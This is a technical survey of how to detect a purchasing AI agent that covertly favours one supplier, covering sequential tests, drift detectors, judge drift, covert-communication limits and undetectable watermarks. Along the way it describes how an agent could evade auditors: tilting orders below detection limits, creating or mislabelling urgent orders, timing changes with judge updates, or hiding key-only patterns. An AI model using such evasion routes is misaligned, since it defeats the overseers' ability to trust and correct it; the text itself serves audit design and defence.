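By order 670 the alarm has sounded about 80% of the time, whereas a single test at that point would catch the agent 90% of the time. The alarm detects less because it must limit false alarms over checks that can continue after every order forever. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a fixed horizon allows a lower threshold, so an auditor who knows that the audit will end can recover some of the lost detection. For 670 orders, a threshold of roughly 70 would keep the false alarm rate at 1%.

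The size of the stake matters as well as the odds. A gambler who bets everything on C at fair odds triples the money if the next order goes to C and loses it all otherwise. Against the tilted agent, this bet returns 1.2 times the stake on average, but the first order to A or B leaves the gambler with nothing to bet. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give a similar example and conclude that the auditor should look at the average logarithm of the payoff, because it determines how fast the money grows in the long run.

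The bet above is designed for a share of 40%. If the agent sends C only 35% of orders, the score shrinks on average, and the alarm sounds only about one time in ten, however long the log grows. The auditor can hedge by splitting the dollar equally among three gamblers who bet on different shares, say 35%, 40% and 50%, and adding up their money. The total is still an e-process. If the true share is 40%, the gambler betting on it starts with a third of the dollar, so it has to multiply its stake by 300 instead of 100 to trigger the alarm alone. This takes at most 113 more orders. The auditor can also revise the bets along the way, as long as each one is placed before the order it concerns.

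Kurečka and colleagues extend the bet to a baseline given as a range. The payoffs must be fair or unfavourable to the gambler for every probability in the range. If the company accepts any share for C up to 35.3%, the auditor sets the odds for 35.3%, and the expected time to detect the 40% agent rises from about 470 orders to about 980. The same tolerance weakened the single test to a similar degree.

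### Odds that change from order to order

The odds can also depend on the context. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the general form, in which each payoff is the likelihood ratio for that context. Suppose the reference policy sends C half of the forklift orders and a fifth of the toner orders. The auditor can bet that the agent's shares are 60% and 24%. The payoff for an order to C is then 1.2 for both products, and the payoff for any other order is 0.8 for forklifts and 0.95 for toner. With these odds, a change in the mix of products causes no extra false alarms.

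The orders don't have to be independent either, but the baseline has to give the right probability for each order given everything that came before it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models generally need this approach because earlier exchanges, tools and user feedback influence what they do next. Suppose the reference policy picks one supplier at random for each session of 20 orders. If the auditor still used a probability of one third for every order, the alarm would go off whenever the first two sessions both went to C. That happens one time in nine, so the false alarm rate would be at least 11% instead of 1%. Betting only on the first order of each session would avoid the problem.

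How the auditor combines evidence across contexts can matter more than the choice of threshold. In one of Kurečka and colleagues' examples, an agent moves mostly left along a line of 13 cells, while a wind that the baseline omits pushes it right. A monitor given the wind's effect in advance would raise the alarm after about 130 steps. A monitor that learned a separate bet for every cell and action took about 2,100 steps, because it had to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. One that used the agent's position to share evidence between cells took about 350.

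A third monitor used only the probability that the baseline had assigned to each outcome. It took about 1,200 steps to detect the wind, and it could not detect it when the agent walked left and right equally often. In that case, the wind made the unlikely outcome more common in one direction and less common in the other, so outcomes rated at 25% still occurred 25% of the time. A purchasing audit that pooled all products would also miss an agent that favoured C for toner and avoided it equally for paper.

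Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 148 cases where the environment fit the baseline, running 300 simulated histories per case. The false alarm rate stayed below the guaranteed 5% limit in all of them.

### A change at an unknown time

The single bet works best if the agent favours C from the start. If the agent instead follows the reference policy for 3,000 orders before a software update gives it the tilt, the score has typically shrunk to about e^−28 by the time of the update. The tilted agent would then have to place about 3,400 more orders to bring the score up to 100.

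The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure. Whenever the score is below 1, the auditor resets it to 1 before the next order. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a new gambler joining with one dollar at every order. The CUSUM score is the amount held by the gambler who currently has the most money.

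With so many fresh starts, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, so the auditor controls the *average run length*, the average number of orders before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) proves that a threshold of 10,000 keeps the average run length at or above 10,000 orders. The gamblers bring in one dollar per order, and at fair odds they can't expect to leave with more than they brought. If one of them has $10,000 when the alarm sounds, then on average at least $10,000 must have come in, which takes at least 10,000 orders.

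The drawback is a slower alarm. In the worst case, the score is at 1 when the tilt begins and takes about ln(10,000)/0.0097 ≈ 950 orders to reach the threshold. For a tilt half as large, it takes about 3,700 orders.

These figures are safe but pessimistic, because the proof uses the total money of all the gamblers, while CUSUM uses only the richest gambler's. A standard approximation puts the true average run length at more than a million orders. It also suggests that a threshold near 100 would give the 10,000 orders the company wanted, with a delay of only about 400 orders. An auditor who knows the reference probabilities can check this by simulation. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up all the gamblers' money. It has the same guarantee as CUSUM at the same threshold, and its alarm comes no later, because the total is never less than the richest gambler's money.

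Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is nearly the shortest possible when false alarms must be very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. At such low false-alarm rates, each tenfold increase in the average run length adds about 237 orders to the delay for the purchasing agent. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that no method can improve on this rate, even one that knows both policies exactly.

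Even if false alarms average 10,000 orders apart, one can come early. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that with a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m orders is at most m/A, which is 10% for the first thousand orders here. If even one false alarm would be very damaging, the auditor can limit the chance of ever raising one by making the gamblers share a single dollar, so that those who join later start with less. For example, the one who joins at order s could get 1/(s(s+1)) dollars. After 3,000 faithful orders, the next gambler starts with about a nine-millionth of a dollar and needs up to 2,100 tilted orders to reach $100. That is still faster than the single bet, but much slower than CUSUM.

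All of these guarantees require a known baseline. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with a sample of earlier documents. As few as 30 were enough to control false alarms in their experiments, although their proof applies only as the sample size grows without bound. They tested the method on clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at a San Francisco hospital system in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to bet on as the notes arrived detected the update faster than monitors that tracked a fixed measure. After the update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure the drafts or cut irrelevant text, and many said the notes had improved.

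### False alarms in monitors that companies use

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared three detectors on a language model's scores for a fixed set of texts. The first was the common method, a rolling z-test, which compares recent scores with the baseline after every new score, with a 5% false alarm rate per comparison. The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, whose threshold Li set on 60 separate streams without drift. The third was an e-process with a 10% limit on false alarms. Each detector ran on 60 streams of 1,200 items per condition. In the streams with drift, a newer version of the scoring model took over at item 300.

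| Detector | False alarms without drift: assistant answers / summaries | Detection of the new version: assistant answers / summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

An alarm from the z-test is poor evidence that anything has changed, because the test raises one in most streams anyway. In 16 of the 60 streams of assistant answers, it raised a false alarm before the new version took over. Its detection rates still look respectable, and its alarms came sooner than the others'. The e-process's 3% is only two streams out of 60, too few to measure the rate precisely, but the 10% limit is mathematically proven and doesn't depend on this experiment.

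Small batches, like repeated checks, can cause false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing every daily batch from the reference data so that there was no drift. The population stability index, a measure lenders often use, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 29 days with batches of 100. It averaged 12.2 days with alarms for batches of 150 and 1.6 for batches of 200.

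The index sorts values into bins and measures how much the share of values in each bin has changed. Singh used ten bins and the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. Even without drift, chance gives such an index an average of about 9/n for a batch of n records, or 0.18 for a batch of 50, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for batch size. A good detector also has to catch real drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the alternatives, hardly ever raised a false alarm, but with its default settings it missed nearly all of the drift that Singh introduced.

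*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) reports an error that is easier to overlook. Its monitor represents an agent's written reasoning as a vector of 128 numbers and measures the distance between the average of 500 approved runs and the average of the latest 100. A threshold set by repeatedly splitting the 500 runs into random halves and measuring the distance between their averages was meant to give 5% false alarms, but about 90% of healthy agents exceeded it.

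The cause is the difference in sample sizes. The noise in the comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 for the two halves, but to 1/500 + 1/100 for the live monitor, which is 50% more. This matters more with 128 numbers than with one, because their random variation mostly averages out and a healthy agent's distance is nearly the same every time. By a rough calculation, that distance is about 50% above the typical distance between halves, while the threshold is only about 20% above it.

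They draw samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs, with replacement, and set the threshold from those. In their simulation, the monitor then passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. But the data were artificial, and the drifted agents scored at least three times the threshold, so the simulation provides little evidence about how well the monitor detects small drifts.

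### Drift in the judge

The log records exactly how many orders went to C. Other aspects of the agent's behaviour, such as whether its stated reason for choosing C is sound, need interpretation. Companies often use a second language model, called a judge, to score them. If the judge's provider updates the model, the scores can change even though the agent behaves as before, and a monitor will report the change as drift in the agent.

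Li's method for separating the two uses *anchors*, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. After every few new items, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap has to come from the judge. If the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes a main alarm to the system under review.

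Li tested this with 200 anchors, rescoring one anchor for every five items. When a newer, more lenient version replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and it never attributed the change to the system. But the main monitor checked only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it.

In a harder test, Li prompted the original judge model to grade more strictly, which lowered scores as a real decline in quality would. When the anchor alarm could come up to 50 items after the main one, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. Allowing 300 items reduced this to 10 runs, but meant waiting longer before trusting a verdict against the system. On summaries, where the stricter instructions changed the scores more, the same change reduced the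 errors from 5 to none.

The anchors have to provide evidence at least as quickly as the main monitor. In a separate test that artificially changed the judge, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 items. The main alarm usually sounded hundreds of items before the anchor alarm, so the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

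Anchors can't reveal a change in how the judge treats material they don't cover. People also have to rescore them if the company's idea of good work changes. If the judge and the agent change together, the method attributes the change to the judge, because Li considers the main alarm unreliable once the judge has changed. An agent that began to favour C in the same week as a judge update could therefore escape suspicion for a while. If the company has kept the agent's earlier outputs, it can rescore them with the new judge and compare the agent's work before and after the update by the same standard.

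## How far outcomes can shift before a test notices

A tilt can be too small for any test to detect, whether the auditor tests once or after every order. The company can still calculate how many orders such a tilt could move. If the auditor knows the reference policy's probabilities exactly, that number is about 9 in a log of 10,000.

### The limit for an exact baseline

Most of the argument comes from research on hidden radio signals. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) ask how much a sender can transmit before a listener can tell the transmission from background noise. In a purchasing log, the reference policy's ordinary randomness corresponds to that noise.

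An auditor who ignores the log and flags 1% of agents at random has a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 1%. A test's gain over guessing is therefore its power minus its false alarm rate. The largest gain any test can achieve is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole logs.

That distance is awkward to calculate for 10,000 orders. The KL divergence is easier, because it adds up over independent choices. If each order contributes d, the whole log contributes D = nd. Pinsker's inequality then limits the gain:

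power − false alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

With D = 0.02, a test's power can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate has a power of at most 11%. This bound is loose here, because even the best test for a steady tilt towards C, which is to count C's orders, would have a power of only about 1.7%.

The next step turns D into a number of orders. When the tilt δ is small, orders to A and B cancel nearly all the evidence from orders to C. What remains is about δ²/(2p₀(1−p₀)) per order, which grows with the square of the tilt. The tilt moves nδ orders in total, and substituting D gives

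nδ ≈ √(2D) × √(np₀(1−p₀))

The second factor is the standard deviation of C's count under the reference policy, which is 47 for 10,000 orders. With D = 0.02, the first factor is 0.2, so the tilt moves about 9 orders, or 0.09 percentage points.

The chance of detection rises gradually beyond that point. A test with a 1% false alarm rate catches a shift of 170 orders, or 1.7 points, 90% of the time. The purchasing agent's tilt of 6.7 points would shift 667 orders, or 14 standard deviations.

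Instead of favouring C at a steady rate, an agent may let each choice depend on earlier ones. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a bound that covers this case too. Training that keeps a language model within D of its original policy can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2D), if the reward's tails under the original policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reference policy chooses independently on each of 10,000 orders, σ = 50 is always large enough for C's count, so D = 0.02 allows an average shift of at most 10 orders. This limit applies to any agent with the same D, because σ depends only on the reference policy.

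Mroueh also gives a cruder bound for any outcome with a limited range. It would allow a shift of 1,000 orders in a total that can lie between 0 and 10,000. The limit for C's count is a hundred times tighter because it is a sum of many small, independent choices, whose random variation mostly cancels out.

The 9 extra orders are also the auditor's worst case because they are spread evenly. If they all fell on Fridays, D would be 0.1 instead of 0.02, because the shift would be concentrated in a fifth as many choices. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for radio signals in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*. For a given D, the total signal is largest when it is spread evenly, so a less even pattern with the same total gives the monitor more evidence.

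### Why the limit grows more slowly than the log

In a log of a million orders, the same D allows a shift of 94 orders. That shift is ten times as large, but the log is a hundred times as long, so the share of orders that can shift falls from 0.09% to 0.009%.

This is a version of the *square-root law* of covert communication. Bash and colleagues prove that a sender can get only about √n bits through n uses of a noisy channel if the listener is to do little better than guess. If the sender attempts much more, either the listener will almost certainly detect it or the intended receiver won't be able to decode the message. In that part of the proof, the listener knows nothing about the sender's code and only measures the signal's average strength. An auditor can do the equivalent by counting C's orders.

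The law has an older counterpart in steganography, hiding messages in ordinary files such as images, where only about √n of a file's n symbols can safely change. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) extends the radio result to channels with a finite set of symbols, which more closely resemble a choice among suppliers. It also describes two cases where the law fails. If the hidden activity produces something that never occurs otherwise, the monitor can recognise it immediately, as an auditor would if the agent ordered from a fourth supplier that the reference policy never uses. If the activity leaves no trace in what the monitor sees, the hidden amount can grow in proportion to n, as when an agent gives C the most valuable third of the orders and the log doesn't include order values.

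Good records of context lower the limit. Ahmadi and colleagues give the monitor all the information it could physically obtain and let it subtract its best prediction of the legitimate signal before testing. The limit then depends on the variation that remains. Suppose the company's price rules dictate the supplier for 9,000 of the 10,000 orders, and the other 1,000 are real ties. An auditor who knows which orders are ties must allow for a standard deviation of 15 orders instead of 47. The shift at D = 0.02 falls from 9 orders to 3, and the auditor can immediately see any departure in the 9,000 orders that the rules decide.

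Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) found a similar trade-off in control systems. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* considers an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine, while the operator may apply any test to the noisy sensor readings. The paper measures damage by the error in the operator's predictions, and detectability by ε, the KL divergence per time step. For a machine with one sensor and a small ε, the extra squared error is at most about 2√ε times the error's normal variance, so an ε of 0.0001 allows an increase of about 2%. The limit is zero at ε = 0, so an attack that no test can distinguish from normal operation does no damage by this measure.

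The cap covers only the measured quantity, which for C's orders is the total in the log. It doesn't cover later consequences that build on one another. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) shows a similar problem in unstable physical systems, where changes that are almost impossible to detect can still grow into large effects.

A tilt of fixed size eventually exceeds the limit, because D grows with every order. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, bet against the hypothesis that players in a repeated game follow a stable strategy. As with a one-time audit, halving the deviation roughly quadruples their guaranteed detection time. They have to specify a minimum deviation in advance, because a test may never reliably detect deviations that can be arbitrarily small. An auditor likewise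 can promise to catch only tilts above a stated size.

### What a tolerance gives away

The square-root law no longer limits how many orders the agent can shift once the company accepts some departure from the baseline. If the company tolerates a tilt of two percentage points, the agent can shift 200 orders in 10,000 and should still pass the audit. This allowance grows in proportion to the number of orders in the log.

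| Orders in the log | Shift at D = 0.02, exact baseline | Shift caught 90% of the time, exact baseline | Shift within a two-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 170 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 94 | 1,700 | 20,000 |

The tolerance hardly matters for 100 orders, because random variation would hide a two-point shift. For a million orders, it lets 20,000 shift unnoticed, when an exact test would probably have caught a shift of 1,700. Lasting uncertainty about the baseline can have the same effect. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude it from their theorem because a monitor that never determines the true noise level may miss a signal that grows in proportion to n.

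The company could instead set its tolerance as a total, such as 200 orders. But a shift of a fixed number of orders gets harder to detect as the log grows. With an exact baseline, a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power, the auditor can detect a shift of 200 orders in a log of up to about 13,800 orders. In a longer log, random variation in C's count is too large for the test to reach that power. The tolerance therefore needs a time period as well as a size, such as 200 orders a year, and the company should check that a year's log is short enough for the test to detect that shift.

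### When a few orders carry most of the money

A count of orders ignores their value. Suppose ten of the 10,000 orders are worth $1 million each and the rest $100 each, so the ten carry 91% of the money. The agent sends all ten to C and follows the reference policy for the others. This raises C's expected count by about 7, or 0.14 standard deviations, which is well within normal variation. But under the reference policy, the chance of all ten going to C is 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

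The log contains the evidence, but counting orders dilutes it with 9,990 that hardly matter. An auditor who adds up money instead finds that C received about $6.7 million more than expected, which is 4.5 standard deviations. Ten orders are too few for the normal curve to be accurate, however. It would put the odds at about one in 260,000, making the result look over four times less likely than it is. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) warns of the same problem in financial and electoral audits, where most errors are zero or small but a few can be large.

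Financial auditors often choose which accounts to check with probability proportional to their dollar value, and statisticians have developed election audits that use the same kind of sampling (Shekhar and Xu, 2023). Their paper, *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, uses weighted samples to estimate what fraction of the money in a set of transactions is misstated. Weighting by value helps when each order takes work to check, for instance because someone has to confirm that all three suppliers were acceptable. A simple random sample of 100 orders would include any of the ten large orders only about one time in ten, while a sample weighted by value would almost certainly include them all.

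Weighting can't remove the underlying limit, which allows much larger shifts when a few orders carry most of the money. At D = 0.02, the agent could shift about $300,000 towards C on average, compared with only about $10,000 if the same $11 million were spread evenly over the 10,000 orders. As actually distributed, the money is statistically equivalent to about 12 equal orders.

The limit can disappear for outcomes with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if an outcome is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can raise its average to any level with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. For example, doubling the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event adds about 0.0004 to the divergence, whether the event is worth a thousand dollars or a billion. With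 light tails, the largest possible shift shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Real order values have a maximum, so they are never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded outcome can still behave as if it were heavy-tailed if its largest values are large enough. They checked two text-scoring models for heavy tails by plotting the scores of thousands of samples, and the results mostly suggested light tails. An auditor can plot order values in the same way before relying on the square-root law.

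A statistical test may be the wrong tool for the few largest orders. With ten orders and a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the auditor can flag the agent only if C gets eight or more. An agent that picks C 40% of the time would be flagged about 1.2% of the time. The company would do better not to let the agent decide these orders.

### Departures that no efficient test can find

The limits so far apply even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. A real auditor will also miss some differences between distributions because finding them would take an impractical amount of computation. The clearest examples are watermarks, hidden marks in a language model's output that let someone identify it later.

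*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) constructs a watermark that is easy to detect with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if the tester chooses the prompts and adapts them to earlier answers. "Efficient" means that computing time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. The proof depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for a newer scheme.

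Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, that only this computational form of undetectability is possible. The marked outputs differ statistically from the originals, and a tester with unlimited time could find the difference, for example by trying every key. So an agent's log could pass every test an auditor can feasibly run and still depart from the reference policy.

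But such a departure can't include a tilt that the auditor could measure. Suppose it raised C's share by half a percentage point. Counting C's orders among about 116,000 orders would reveal the tilt with a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power. That count would be an efficient test that works without the key, which contradicts the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about the quality of a model's output. Any quality measure that is efficient to compute, including one that covers many outputs together, must stay the same, because otherwise it would distinguish the two models.

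An audit needs measures that cover many outputs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a watermark that makes an image generator produce only excellent pictures of dogs. Each picture would pass inspection, and the bias would appear only in a collection of them. Undetectability rules this out, but weaker guarantees that protect only the distribution of a single output allow it. Conversely, *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) states that any watermark that distorts the model's output distribution is detectable, and lists four earlier schemes to which this applies.

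The agent's choices can hide a pattern that only the holder of the key can recognize. For instance, they could carry a signature while C's share of the orders, the money and the Friday deliveries all stayed the same. But the choices must vary enough to carry it. Christ and colleagues show that an undetectable scheme can't mark outputs that the model produces with little randomness, because those outputs appear so often that a change in their probabilities would be noticed.

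The guarantee for measurable tilts also holds only if someone measures them. A computer can quickly calculate C's share of the orders for each delivery city, but an auditor who never runs that calculation can miss a tilt towards C in Leeds.

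## Choosing the baseline

The sample sizes and detection limits above assume that a faithful agent would send supplier C a third of the orders. But that share depends on the mix of orders. If the mix changes, an auditor who still expects a third can flag a faithful agent or clear a tilted one.

### When the mix of orders changes

Suppose C is the fastest supplier, and the trusted policy picks it for 60% of urgent orders and 20% of routine ones. When a third of the orders are urgent, C's overall share is

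(1/3) × 60% + (2/3) × 20% = 33.3%

If urgent orders rise to half of the workload, the share becomes

(1/2) × 60% + (1/2) × 20% = 40%

C now gets as many orders as it got from the tilted agent, though the policy hasn't changed. The one-time test on 670 orders, which has a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, would flag this policy about 90% of the time. A longer log makes this error more likely, because the test gets better at detecting a difference the agent didn't cause.

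It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a real change. Suppose a third of the orders are urgent, and an agent picks C for 30% of the urgent orders and 35% of the routine ones. The agent has halved C's share of urgent orders from 60%, but C's share of all orders is still 33.3%, so a test of that total can't detect the change. An auditor who tested only the urgent orders would need about 33 of them, or a log of about 100 orders, to detect it with a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power.

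Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models avoid statistical traps, defines it as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups. A full reversal is possible here too. If an agent picks C for 55% of urgent orders and 18% of routine ones, it picks C less often than the trusted policy does in both groups. But if half of the orders are now urgent, C's overall share still rises from 33.3% to 36.5%.

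The paradox also appears in tests of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall figures showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts the models got significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

If the auditor knows the trusted policy's probabilities, they can correct the baseline by adding up those probabilities over the orders actually in the log. For 150 urgent and 150 routine orders, the expected number for C is 90 + 30 = 120, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so a count of 120 is unremarkable.

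If the baseline comes from an old log, the auditor can stratify, comparing the agent with the baseline separately for urgent and routine orders. To get a single figure, the auditor then reweights, combining C's shares in the two groups using the same mix of urgent and routine orders for both logs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses this idea to divide a drop in a model's accuracy into a part due to different cases and a part due to different results on similar cases. Economists have used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition since 1973 to divide gaps between groups in much the same way. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) extends it to machine learning.

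For example, suppose half of the orders are now urgent, and an agent picks C for 70% of them and for 20% of routine orders. C's share has risen from 33.3% to 45%. The old policy would have picked C for 40% of orders on the new mix, so the workload accounts for 6.7 points of the rise and the agent for 5. On the old mix, the agent would have picked C for 36.7% of orders, so its part would be only 3.3 points. Both splits are valid. Using the new mix measures how many real orders the agent moved to C, so it is probably the better choice for an audit, but the auditor should choose before seeing the results.

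Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. If only 5% of the logged orders are urgent and the chosen mix is half urgent, each urgent order has to count ten times. A log of 1,000 orders then provides about as much information as 190 would without reweighting. If the log contains no urgent orders, reweighting can't show how the agent handles them.

### Contexts that the log omits or the agent creates

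An auditor can stratify only by what the log records. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video. The agent's operator had reviewers score 2,611 of the interviews between March and August 2026. Two reviewers' scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations on interviews from the same batches. When the stricter one joined in May, the average score stopped rising. From early May to August, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change of reviewers lowered scores by 0.34, which hid most of the improvement.

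Zhang and Esposito could correct for differences between the two reviewers because both had scored interviews from the same batches. They could not correct for changes in the mix of interviews because the recordings had no information about the job or the candidate. The company's other records show that software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May, and that the share of applicants who came by referral fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. Zhang and Esposito still doubt that these changes explain the whole improvement, because scores rose in the areas that engineers had worked on and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

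Stratifying can also hide a tilt if the agent influences the context. Suppose the purchasing agent decides when to reorder and waits until stocks are nearly gone, so half of its orders become urgent. It then picks C for exactly 60% of urgent orders and 20% of routine ones. A stratified audit finds no departure, even though the delays have raised C's share of all orders to 40%. An agent that fills in the urgency field itself could do the same by labelling routine orders as urgent.

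The auditor therefore needs to separate the steps that lead to an order. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, describe each step by how one variable depends on its direct causes, and attribute a change in the outcome to the steps that changed. Sales determine how fast the stock runs down, the agent decides when to reorder, and the order's urgency influences the choice of supplier. If urgent orders have increased while sales have stayed steady, the agent has changed when it reorders. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives an example of a shift with an innocent cause, in which user activity changes only because more of the users are young. A purchasing audit should stratify by facts that the agent can't affect, such as sales, and test the share of urgent orders as another outcome.

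*Skill Following* (2026) shows that comparisons can mislead when an agent chooses its own contexts. It studies agents that decide when to load a "skill", a set of stored instructions for a type of task. Comparing tasks where the agent loaded a skill with tasks where it didn't can make skills look helpful even when they lower performance on the tasks where the agent uses them. On one programming benchmark, 3 of 13 models showed such a contradiction.

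Grouping orders by something that happened after the choice can create a pattern that isn't in the agent's choices. Suppose orders arrive late if the product is scarce or the supplier is slow, and the agent ignores scarcity when it chooses. Among late orders for plentiful products, the supplier was usually slow, because scarcity can't explain the delay. An auditor who examined only late orders would conclude that the agent sends orders for plentiful products to slow suppliers. This is Berkson's paradox, which comes from selecting cases by a common effect of two causes.

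### Where a baseline can come from

| Baseline | Data it needs | Departures it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's known probabilities | Its probability for each option in every logged context | Faults that the agent shares with the reference |
| Reference policy rerun on the same contexts | Complete saved contexts and a working copy of the reference | Shared faults, and effects of contexts that the agent created |
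| Human experts | Independent choices by several people on the same orders | Habits that the experts share, and tilts smaller than their disagreements |
| Peer group of agents | Logs of other agents doing the same job | Faults common to the group |
| The agent's own past | An earlier log that includes context | A tilt present from the start, and slow drift if the baseline keeps moving |
| Stated objective | The objective's exact weights, and estimates of how rejected options would have turned out | Tilts among equally good options |

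The baseline is most precise when the reference policy's choice probabilities are known, but few reference policies have known probabilities. Old purchasing software may contain an explicit rule that gives them. When a language model reasons before it chooses, its probability of picking C is a sum over every line of reasoning it might have written, so the auditor has to estimate that probability by running the model repeatedly.

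Rerunning the reference on the agent's own orders corrects for changes in the workload. One rerun per order doubles the variance of the comparison, while ten add only 10%. The saved context must include everything the reference would have seen at the time, such as the day's prices and stock levels. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends fixing the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory across runs, and measuring normal variation separately for each type of scenario and accumulated state.

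The auditor should also compare repeated runs of the reference with each other. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) ran an agent on 49 tasks with and without added skills. The average pass rate changed by only 0.34 points, but the two sets of runs differed in 696 places. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs, because the agent ran only once per task in each condition.

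Human experts are the natural reference for work that people used to do, just as chess investigators compare a suspect's moves with those expected at the player's rating. But experts disagree. The two reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study nearly agreed on whether the video froze, but they were 1.4 standard deviations apart on delays in the agent's replies, where they had to judge how long was too long. A company that compared its agent with one buyer in spring and another in summer could mistake the difference between the buyers for drift. To prevent this, Zhang and Esposito advise having two people judge part of every batch, with at least one person working on all the batches.

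A peer group can serve as the baseline when an agent has no suitable predecessor. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, defines a peer group as agents that share a purpose, role or software framework. An agent that gradually changes its own record can't change its peers' records the same way. But if one vendor supplied all the agents and they all send C 40% of their orders, the group average is also 40%, so none of them stands out.

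Language models seem to share many faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for clustered choices, peers with a correlation of 0.77 provide at most as much information as 1.3 independent peers, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five. The measured correlations are for forecasting errors, so those for choices among suppliers could be quite different.

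Choosing peers from different developers may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer, use the same architecture or are individually accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and others. The models' errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this correlation.

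The agent's own past is often the easiest baseline to obtain. If C's share rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, an auditor who compares each day with the one before would need nearly six million orders a day to detect the change reliably, yet the share would rise from 33.3% to 40% in 67 days. Sharif's proposal therefore requires a long-term baseline, preferably 90 days, as well as a 24-hour one. If the 90-day window also moves forward, it lags about 45 days behind a steady drift, so C's current share would be about 4.5 points above the baseline. With a drift ten times slower, that gap would never exceed half a point, although C would gain more than seven points in two years.

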